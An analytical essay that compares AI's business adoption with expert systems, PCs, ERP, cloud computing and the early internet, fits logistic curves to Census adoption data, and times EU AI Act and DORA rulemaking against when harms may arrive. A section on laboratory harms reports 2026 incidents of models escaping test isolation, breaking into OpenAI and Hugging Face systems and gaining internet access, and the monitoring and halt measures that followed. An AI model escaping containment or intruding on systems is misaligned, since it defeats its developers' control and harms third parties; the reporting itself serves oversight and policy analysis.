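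Repenning and Kieffer take the 95 per cent failure rate that MIT NANDA reported for AI as a sign that companies are repeating GM's mistake, but that figure is too unreliable to be strong evidence. A company can also cancel a disappointing AI trial far more cheaply than GM could replace a factory. If the comparison with GM holds, AI would fail mainly in companies that automate work they do not understand.

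Expert systems are the most discouraging precedent. These programs, popular in the 1980s, applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. Some worked well. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose the parts for each computer it sold, and estimated that the program saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But each new rule could conflict with the old ones, so the systems became harder to maintain as they grew. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and many companies let their systems fall out of use. If AI followed the same course, spending and use would fall for years, and only some of its methods would survive inside ordinary software.

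A forecaster who used personal computers as the precedent would expect AI use to spread slowly but steadily through the workforce, without retrenchment. Employees and departments often bought PCs without waiting for the company's computing staff, much as employees now use their own AI accounts. Many PC manufacturers failed, but use kept rising. According to US Census Bureau surveys, about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and about half did in 1997.

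People and businesses used the early commercial internet more every year, even as investors retreated. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, and telecommunications companies that had borrowed to lay cables, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt. The cheap capacity they left behind carried some of the growing traffic. If AI followed this pattern, suppliers would fail and companies would postpone data centres while use kept growing.

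Counting cases does not settle the matter, because the result depends on which technologies are included. Among the six technologies, expert systems are the only clear example of business use falling for at least a year after a peak, a rate of one in six. Counting only ERP and the cloud gives none in two, while counting only expert systems and GM's robots gives at least one in two. All these counts also overrepresent technologies that lasted, because people seldom write histories of office products that companies tried and forgot.

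A better way to choose is to ask whether the cause of each outcome is present now. Expert systems declined because they became more expensive to maintain without getting much better. AI models are still improving quickly, and companies can replace an old model without rewriting thousands of rules. The internet's suppliers failed because they had borrowed against revenue that came too late, and AI's suppliers face the same risk. The early internet is therefore the closest match on present evidence. Premise 3 is at best half right, because ERP and the cloud lack this risk, which is the one most likely to interrupt AI's growth. If new models stopped improving on old ones while the cost of checking their output kept rising, expert systems would become the better comparison.

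## What the precedents imply for forecasts of AI deployment

ERP and cloud computing are precedents for how companies buy and use a technology, so they can correct only AI forecasts about buying and use. Some of the best-known forecasts are instead about what AI models will be able to do. Premise 4, that companies will deploy AI more slowly than leading forecasts predict, therefore depends on what each forecast is about and how much delay it already includes.

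### Four kinds of forecast

Forecasts of AI's pace may refer to what models can do, how many firms use them, how intensively those firms use them, or how much work AI does without supervision. These milestones can be years apart. Suppose that in 2027 a company starts selling a model that settles routine insurance claims as well as a trained employee. Half of all insurers might pay for it by 2029 and use it for a third of their claims by 2031, but not let it pay out money unsupervised until 2033. If one forecaster had predicted that AI would handle insurance claims in 2027 and another had predicted 2033, both could say they were right.

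The history of ERP and cloud computing is most useful for forecasting AI's adoption rate, because Eurostat counted cloud users in much the same way as the Census Bureau counts AI users. It helps somewhat in forecasting how heavily firms will use AI, since the share of firms renting computing power shows how quickly light cloud use became heavier. It is a weak guide to how much work AI will do unsupervised, because ERP changed how employees recorded and shared information but left most decisions to them. ERP's history does show how long a company takes to redesign a process once it has decided to.

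The two precedents are almost no help in forecasting what models can do. Those capabilities depend on research, chips and training data, and customers affect them only indirectly, by helping to pay for the next model.

### Three views of what sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and institutions set the pace of AI deployment. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so it could still have very large effects. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the law journal Jotwell, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides with the same title as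 the essay, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), keeps this view while expecting models to go on improving quickly. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to pass clinical trials, which take years. They treat such obstacles as problems to work on, for instance by making drug testing faster, so their estimate of "decades" is not fixed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so helps to build its own successors. Even then, he argues, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

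*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, gives the most weight to progress inside the laboratories. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Its team has since moved its dates in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the team had put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028.

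In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, which is roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

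Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped progress up 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They lean towards thinking that their model was wrong, rather than that something very unexpected happened. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so the forecast could change substantially again.

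The third source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks the same people for numerical forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4 per cent in November 2024. This is a forecast of intensity, and the only one of the three views that gives a number for deployment.

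The panel expects advanced AI capabilities much later than Lifland and colleagues do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047.

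Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, found it hard to see a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. But both could be right about deployment dates. In 2027, a laboratory could build AI able to do all office work, and companies could still take until the 2040s to hand most of that work over.

The main disagreement is over whether very capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own use. If AI does most AI research, it may soon produce systems that repair a company's records, write the audit trail and persuade the regulator. Kapoor and his co-authors doubt that AI will do most AI research. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously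 rejected them. The opposing evidence comes largely from checkable tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August revision by the *AI 2027* team, cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, but on tasks with verifiable answers.

Lifland and colleagues may be right about research, where a bad experiment wastes only some computing time. But a claims department's work is mostly open-ended and carries liability, so AI laboratories are likely to automate their own work well before most of their customers do.

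### How short-range forecasts have done

Long-range forecasts of deployment cannot be checked yet, but some short-range ones can. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they expect to in the next six months. At the start of 2025 about 9 per cent of firms expected to, and Allen notes that actual use had reached that figure by the end of June. Firms' later expectations cover the use of AI in any business function, which is a broader question, and can also be checked using the fortnightly results compiled by Kent Applied.

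| When firms answered | Expected to use AI within six months (%) | Used AI about six months later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 (older, narrower question) | about 9 | about 9 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22 | 21.1, average from mid-May to late July 2026 |
| December 2025 to early May 2026 | 20 to 23 | 20.6 to 25.0, mid-June to early November 2026 |

Bonney and colleagues reported the 22 per cent figure. About 18 per cent of firms were using AI when they answered, so firms expected a rise of four percentage points, and the actual rise was a little over three. The plans that the U.S. Census Bureau reported for the following months turned out too low. Between December and early May, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months never exceeded 23 per cent, but 25 per cent were using it by early November.

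Firms' plans have therefore predicted their AI use to within about two percentage points, with errors in both directions. Plans may also give some warning of a change in use. Goldschlag found that expected use began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use sped up. If companies were about to abandon AI, the share expecting to use it should drop towards or below the share already using it. In the first half of 2026, the share expecting to use it was still higher.

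Ramp's first published projection is harder to judge, because 2026 is not over and Ramp does not appear to have published the result. In October 2025, Ramp Economics Lab projected that the average contract with an AI supplier would be worth $1 million in 2026, up from $530,000 in 2025 and $39,000 in 2023. The projection was cautious compared with the earlier boom, since it assumed that the average would slightly less than double after growing almost 14-fold in two years.

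Average contract value is also a poor test of retrenchment. Suppose nine customers have $100,000 contracts and one has a $1 million contract, for an average of $190,000. If the nine smaller customers leave, the average rises to $1 million.

Ramp was right to guess that the dip in AI adoption in September 2025 might be temporary. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, also by Ramp, put the rate at 46.6 per cent by January 2026.

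The expert panel's nearest-term forecast of AI capability looks cautious. In April and May 2026, the panel estimated the length of software tasks, measured by how long a human expert takes, that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred over a similar period. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

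Companies had an easier job than either the panel or the scenario's authors, because they were predicting their own behaviour only six months ahead.

### When half of American firms would use AI

A simple way to extend the Census figures is to fit a logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve:

p(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p is the adoption rate at time t, L is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of L, and k is the speed. If every firm eventually adopts, so that L is 100 per cent, the number of users for each non-user grows by a constant percentage a year. The time until half of firms use AI is then

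T = ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ k

In early 2026 this formula was almost useless, because a small change in one survey figure could move its forecast by more than a year. The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025 to 19.8 per cent in the two weeks to April 19, 2026. Those figures give a k of 0.39, which implies that half of firms would use AI 3.6 years later, in late 2029. If the November figure had been 18 per cent, k would have been 0.28 and the forecast would have been 5.0 years, or spring 2031.

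This small difference matters because k is calculated from the change between two readings. The measured rise was 2.5 percentage points, and a starting point 0.7 points higher removes more than a quarter of it. The formula then divides by the smaller k, which turns the error into one of several years. Errors of that size are quite likely in a single survey. In early 2026 the national rate fell from 18.9 to 17.5 per cent in two weeks, and it is unlikely that one in fourteen AI users had stopped using it.

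Newer readings make the forecast much less sensitive to the starting rate. By October 4, 2026, the rate was 24.6 per cent. If the starting rate was 17.3 per cent, half of firms would be using AI in December 2028. If it was 18 per cent, they would be doing so in April 2029. The 0.7-point difference now shifts the date by about three months, compared with almost a year and a half using the earlier readings.

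Averages over twelve weeks are steadier still, since each firm in the panel answers once in that time. The average was 17.9 per cent in the first twelve weeks of the new question and 23.3 per cent in the last twelve before the Bureau reworded it. The midpoints of these periods are about eight months apart, which gives a k of 0.48. For every 100 non-users, the number of users is growing by about 62 per cent a year. From late August 2026, the midpoint of the later period, the wait is

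ln(0.767 ÷ 0.233) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 2.5 years

so half of firms would use AI in early 2029. Other choices of k give other dates from the same starting point.

| Where k comes from | k per year | Half of US firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI, winter to spring 2026 | 0.30 | August 2030 |
| AI, late 2025 to autumn 2026 | 0.48 | February 2029 |
| AI, older question, 2023 to 2025 | 0.53 | November 2028 |
| AI, early summer to late summer 2026 | 0.64 | July 2028 |
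| Cloud computing in the EU, 2016 to 2024 | 0.17 | July 2033 |

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the older series rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The levels of the two series are not comparable, but the series rose at similar speeds, which makes a k of about 0.5 more believable than eight months of data alone could. The k of 0.64 comes from the steepest stretch, and AMR's forecast for ERP shows the risk of extrapolating from such a stretch.

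The last row is based on the cloud's rate of adoption in the EU, where firms took about eight years to go from 20 to 50 per cent use. If American firms took up AI at that rate from now on, half would be using it in 2033. But AI has spread nearly three times as fast so far, and forecasters should give three years of data on AI itself more weight than the speed of a different technology on another continent.

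The ceiling, L, is a bigger problem for the forecast. With L at 60 per cent, the same twelve-week averages imply that half of firms will use AI by March 2030, about a year later than with L at 100 per cent. With L at 45 per cent, the share never reaches half. The Census data cannot show which ceiling is right, because curves with different ceilings look alike until they begin to flatten. More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen, and a house painter with one assistant may never need AI. Cloud adoption suggests a ceiling above 50 per cent, since 52.7 per cent of EU firms were paying for cloud services in 2025 and the share was still rising, but that survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees.

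All these dates are for when half of firms would be using AI, counting every firm equally regardless of size. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses already paid for AI in September 2026, but that figure covers only Ramp's customers. Large firms are also ahead of the rest. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, and at their recent pace half of them would be using AI in the first half of 2027. Most American employees may therefore work for a company that uses AI well before most companies use it.

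### Adding a retrenchment to the curve

The effect of a retrenchment depends on which measure of adoption falls. ERP licence sales, which track new adopters, fell by 10 per cent in 1999, according to Gartner, and recovered in 2000. On the curve with k at 0.48, about 7.5 per cent of all firms adopted AI in the year to August 2026. If 10 per cent fewer firms adopted it in the following year and growth then returned to its old pace, the date by which half of firms use AI would be delayed by only about three months.

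In a harsher scenario, the number of users falls by 10 per cent, though the number of ERP users never clearly fell. Adoption would drop from 23.3 to 20.9 per cent over a year and then grow again at its previous rate. This would add about 15 months, because adoption would fall for 12 months and take another three to return to 23.3 per cent.

A 10 per cent fall in the number of businesses using AI would require a marked change in behaviour. Ramp Economics Lab found that barely half of the companies subscribing to an AI product in 2022 were still subscribed at the end of that year, compared with more than 80 per cent in 2024. Even if a fifth of users left every year, the total would fall that far only if new adopters replaced no more than half of them.

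The cloud's slowdown was different: AWS's growth rate more than halved in 2023, but its revenue kept rising. Halving k for two years and then restoring it models a similar slowdown and delays the forecast by exactly one year. But AI adoption may not recover in the same way, because Azure's recovery came from demand for AI. If k halved permanently, the delay would be about two and a half years.

| Course after August 2026 | Half of US firms | Delay |
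|---|---|---|
| No interruption | February 2029 | – |
| New adopters down 10% for a year | May 2029 | 3 months |
| Growth at half speed for two years | February 2030 | 1 year |
| Number of users down 10% over a year | May 2030 | 15 months |
| Growth at half speed permanently | August 2031 | 2½ years |

A few years of slow growth would delay widespread use of AI more than a fall that companies quickly reverse, although people watching for a retreat tend to look for the fall because it makes headlines. Except for the permanent slowdown, every delay in the table is shorter than the two-year difference in timing between the slowest and fastest adoption speeds measured for AI in 2026 alone.

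### How far to move a forecast

The precedents justify moving the forecast date for AI adoption modestly later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance to no interruption, 30 per cent to a temporary slowdown that delays adoption by a year, and 10 per cent to a permanent one that delays it by two and a half years. The average delay is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.55 years, or between six and seven months. Those probabilities are guesses, but doubling both chances of a slowdown would still raise the average delay to only about 13 months. A reasonable central estimate for when half of American firms will have adopted AI is late 2029, with a range from mid-2028 to about 2033. The range extends further on the late side because a low ceiling on adoption or a lasting slowdown could add years, while adoption is unlikely to come much sooner.

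Forecasts of intensity need a wider range more than they need a higher or lower central estimate. The share of EU firms renting computing power, a rough measure of serious cloud use, rose from about 6 per cent in 2018 to 15 per cent in 2025, which gives a k of 0.15. If AI-assisted work hours grew at that speed from 4 per cent in late 2024, they would reach about 9 per cent in 2030, half of the 18 per cent that the panel forecast. The comparison is loose, because one figure counts firms and the other counts hours. The panel's forecast could just as plausibly be too low. The panel made it before the rapid growth in token use of 2026, and by May of that year AI had nearly reached the task length that the panel expected for December. Intensity could also fall abruptly, because a small group of firms accounts for most spending.

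ERP's history is a reason to delay forecasts of unsupervised AI work more than forecasts of other AI uses. If a model good enough to run a claims department goes on sale in January 2028, a company that starts installing it at once and takes as long as a typical SAP customer would finish in October 2029 and begin to benefit in August 2030. AI may shorten the technical part of the installation, but most companies will not start at once. Two to three years between a capable model and a working process is therefore a fair starting estimate for an early adopter, but too short for an average one.

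None of this changes forecasts of what AI can do, except one that uses revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, dated the automated coder partly by extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue, which they assumed would grow five- to seven-fold a year. Anthropic's growth of 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, slightly below that range. If customers cut back, this method would give a later date even if models were improving as fast as before, though a real shortage of money would eventually slow the models' improvement too. The update gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, which does not depend on customers.

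Premise 4 is therefore weaker than it looks, mainly because few leading forecasts of deployment are fast enough for the precedents to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor expect deployment to take decades, and the expert panel expects only 18 per cent of work hours to involve AI in 2030. The fast dates come from Lifland and colleagues, who are forecasting what AI will be able to do. The history of ERP and the cloud justifies moving their 2027 date back by several years if it is read as the year in which companies hand over their office work, but gives almost no reason to move it if it is read as the year in which the technology could exist.

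## How much time governance institutions have

Premise 5 of the argument from precedent is that slower deployment gives governance institutions more time. Governance time runs from the date a rule takes effect to the date the harm becomes serious, so

change in governance time = delay in the harm − delay in the rule

A slowdown therefore helps only against harms that depend on companies deploying AI, and only if it delays those harms more than it delays the rules against them.

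### Harms that grow with adoption

Faulty automated decisions do more damage as more companies automate. If 100 lenders each use AI to decide 10,000 loan applications a year, and the AI wrongly refuses 1 per cent of applicants, 10,000 people a year miss out on loans they should have had. With 1,000 such lenders, the number is 100,000. But one large bank that decides a million applications a year at the same error rate would wrongly refuse as many people as the 100 smaller lenders, so the share of firms using AI is only a rough guide to when this harm becomes serious.

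Job loss depends on how much work firms hand over to AI. A firm whose staff use it to draft emails has little reason to dismiss anyone. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment by only 0.7 per cent over three years. Widespread job loss may therefore come some years after half of firms have adopted AI. Programmers could lose jobs sooner, because engineering teams account for most of the heavy spending on AI.

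Businesses also become more dependent on a few suppliers as they use AI more. European regulators already worry about how an outage at a technology supplier used by many banks would affect the financial sector, according to Insurance Journal (2025). An outage at an AI supplier becomes much more serious once the employees who could do the work themselves have left.

A retrenchment would probably postpone all three of these harms, and for them premise 5 is plausible.

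### Harms that need only one capable model

A criminal who uses AI to break into computer networks needs access to only one capable model, even if few other people use it. The same is true of someone who wants help making a dangerous pathogen. Loss of control inside a laboratory, where an AI system acts against its developer's instructions and the developer struggles to stop it, can happen even if the developer has no customers.

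OpenAI had two incidents of this last kind in 2026. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that researchers could measure the full risk, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it also introduced automated monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must stop the run.

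A second such incident occurred about a month later, on September 20, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and has since resumed frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI's November 18 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

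Both incidents happened during research and testing. Even if every business customer had cancelled that summer, the models would still have existed and OpenAI would still have been testing them. The incidents are evidence that this kind of harm can arise without adoption, but because the known damage was limited, they are much weaker evidence about when it will become serious. OpenAI had already allowed for harm before deployment in its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the company's "Critical" level of capability, "irrespective of deployment plans".

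The strongest models may also stay inside the companies that make them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

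These sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that stronger models exist. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If companies do hold back their best models, surveys of business adoption will become a worse guide to danger, because no business will be able to buy the models that matter most.

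The number of recorded software flaws has also surged, passing 100,000 for the year by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The count does not measure attacks, since many of the people who find flaws want to fix them. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. A few security teams with capable models could produce much of such a surge, regardless of whether a quarter or half of all firms use AI.

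Business adoption still affects these harms indirectly. Customers help pay for the next model, so a long slump in revenue could delay it. When companies give agents access to their systems, attackers have more targets.

Slower adoption can also make cyberattacks worse. OpenAI's policy paper describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may help defenders more than attackers because defenders can find and repair weaknesses before hacking ability spreads widely. Suppose a hospital plans to spend 2027 using AI to repair its old software, and attackers get a much better model in 2028. If the hospital cuts its AI budget and postpones the repairs to 2029, its software will still have the flaws when attackers get that model. OpenAI sells AI to defenders and gains if they hurry, but the same reasoning applies to any supplier's tools.

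### How long the EU AI Act took

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case of how long it takes to regulate AI by law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the later dates.

| Date | What happens | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply | 3 years 9 months |
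| 2 August 2025 | Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models apply | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring apply | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices apply | 7 years 3 months |

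General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that their suppliers had legal duties for a year before the Commission could investigate them, order corrections or impose fines. Careful suppliers may have complied from the start, but the Commission could not use these powers against a careless supplier that caused harm until August 2026.

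The Commission's AI Office has strong powers. It can demand documents and commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The largest fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the supplier's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

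Five years and three months somewhat overstates how long the EU took to react to general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal contained no rules written for these models, which soon became the most important kind of AI, and lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations. The Commission could enforce them three years and eight months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Lawmakers were already working on a suitable bill, which must have saved time.

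The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment by 16 months and those for AI inside products by 12 months in July, days before the deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives two main reasons in its recitals. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Member states should have designated those authorities by August 2025. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, in practice, a country can begin enforcement only once it has set up its authority.

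Lawmakers fell behind even without a market slump, because they postponed these duties by 16 months while AI adoption was rising. That is slightly longer than the 15 months by which a one-tenth fall in the number of firms using AI would delay adoption.

The postponement also gives suppliers more time to qualify for an exemption. A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company with a recruitment tool that would fail the new tests therefore has a reason to start selling it by December 2027, much as the Year 2000 deadline led companies to buy ERP systems earlier. The exemption will matter less if suppliers keep updating their systems, because a significant design change ends it.

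The Commission first wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the completion of the standards. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Companies can plan for a fixed date, but they may have to comply without knowing exactly what compliance involves.

Amending the Act took about eight months, much less time than making it. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, the Council of the EU gave its final approval on June 29, 2026, and the amendment took effect on July 27, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendment also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans have applied since December 2, 2026, less than five months after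 the EU signed the amendment. But few people defend such systems, and eight months would be optimistic for a rule that large companies oppose.

### How long the rules on cloud suppliers took

Cloud computing shows how long regulators can wait before acting. Amazon launched a trial version of its rented computing service on August 25, 2006, according to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026). The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, published draft recommendations on the cloud in May 2017 and the final version that December, according to HSF Kramer's *Outsourcing to the cloud* (2018). The recommendations applied from July 2018, almost 12 years after Amazon's launch, and were addressed to banks, investment firms and their supervisors, but not to cloud suppliers.

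The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) introduced binding rules on suppliers, with the aim of keeping financial firms running through technical failures and cyberattacks. The Commission proposed it on September 24, 2020. The Council and the European Parliament settled their positions in late 2021 and reached a provisional agreement in May 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulation on digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. DORA, enacted as the European Union's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022), entered into force on January 16, 2023 and applied from January 17, 2025.

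Supervisors then had to decide which suppliers were critical. They collected records of financial firms' technology contracts, judged how hard each supplier would be to replace, and gave the suppliers a chance to object. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published on November 18, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

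| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a proposal | August 2006 | September 2020 | 14 years 1 month |
| Negotiating the law | September 2020 | December 2022 | 2 years 3 months |
| Giving firms time to prepare | December 2022 | January 2025 | 2 years 1 month |
| Choosing the suppliers to supervise | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 months |

The whole process took more than 19 years, but about three-quarters of that time passed before anyone proposed the law. The law then took four years and four months to go from proposal to application, close to the five years and three months between the AI Act's proposal and enforceable rules on general-purpose models. Five years from proposal is therefore a reasonable assumption for a large new EU law.

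Waiting was sensible for part of that time. In 2006 hardly any bank depended on cloud computing, and a law written then would probably have regulated the wrong things. By 2018, when the recommendations applied, 26 per cent of EU firms bought cloud services. The share was 36 per cent when the Commission proposed DORA and about half when DORA began to apply. No failure at a cloud supplier has yet caused a financial crisis, so the rules came before any such harm. The delay could have done harm if banks had moved their main systems to the cloud faster.

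The cloud slowdown of 2022 and 2023 came in the middle of this process but seems to have made little difference to it. Lawmakers agreed on DORA before the slowdown was severe, and DORA applied from the date they had set. At most, slower growth may have delayed banks' dependence on the cloud by about a year, whereas proposing DORA in 2015 would have given lawmakers five extra years.

### A two-year retrenchment on the calendar

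Suppose a harm becomes serious when half of American firms use AI, which would be February 2029 if nothing interrupted adoption. Suppose also that lawmakers propose a rule in December 2026 and it takes effect five years later, in December 2031. A retrenchment that delays adoption by two years, longer than most of the interruptions considered for the adoption curve, would move the harm to February 2031, still ten months before the rule takes effect.

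For comparison, suppose another harm needs only one capable model and would also become serious in February 2029. The date is an assumption, not a forecast. The table also includes a case in which lawmakers see the retrenchment, become less concerned, and propose the rule a year later.

| What the harm depends on | Course of events | Harm becomes serious | Rule takes effect | Governance time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
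| Adoption | No interruption | February 2029 | December 2031 | −34 months |
| Adoption | Retrenchment | February 2031 | December 2031 | −10 months |
| Adoption | Retrenchment, proposal a year late | February 2031 | December 2032 | −22 months |
| One capable model | No interruption | February 2029 | December 2031 | −34 months |
| One capable model | Retrenchment | February 2029 | December 2031 | −34 months |
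| One capable model | Retrenchment, proposal a year late | February 2029 | December 2032 | −46 months |

The retrenchment narrows the gap for the harm that depends on adoption, but the rule still comes ten months too late. It gives lawmakers no extra time to address the harm that doesn't depend on adoption, and they lose a year if they respond by slowing down. In practice, a deep retrenchment might also delay new models by reducing suppliers' funding, especially for suppliers with large debts. If new models came six months later, lawmakers could lose up to six months without being worse off.

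Lawmakers are better placed where they have already started. The AI Act's duties for recruitment and credit scoring will apply in December 2027, 14 months before half of American firms use AI on the uninterrupted curve. Without the postponement the margin would have been 30 months. (European firms may reach the halfway point at a different time.)

A quicker procedure helps with both kinds of harm. If lawmakers could address a harm by amending an existing law in eight months, as the EU did in 2026, a proposal made in December 2026 would take effect in August 2027. That would give them 18 months of governance time whether or not adoption slowed. This is an improvement of nearly four and a half years over the five-year rule, more than twice the improvement from the two-year retrenchment.

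Companies can act faster still. OpenAI published initial guidelines for the safety of frontier training on September 28, 2026, eight days after its research model gained internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement learning run, a method that trains models by rewarding success. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

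A company can withdraw its own guidelines as quickly as it wrote them, and outsiders may be unable to check whether it follows them. Laws on internal models are only beginning to address these problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and EU rules, covers released models and "in some cases" models used internally, where the risk comes from oversight being evaded. Company safeguards are therefore the most likely to be ready in time for harms inside a laboratory, but they are also the easiest to abandon.

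### What a retrenchment might do to policy

In 1980 David Collingridge described a problem in controlling technology that is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

A retrenchment could ease both sides of the dilemma for a while. Thousands of companies would have tried AI, so regulators would have real failures to study, but fewer companies would depend on it. Suppose 40 insurers let AI agents settle claims and 25 stop. A regulator could compare the two groups' errors and write a rule before the 25 start again. None of the 25 would have to rebuild a working department to comply. Standards bodies, whose lateness was one reason for the EU's postponement, would also have time to catch up.

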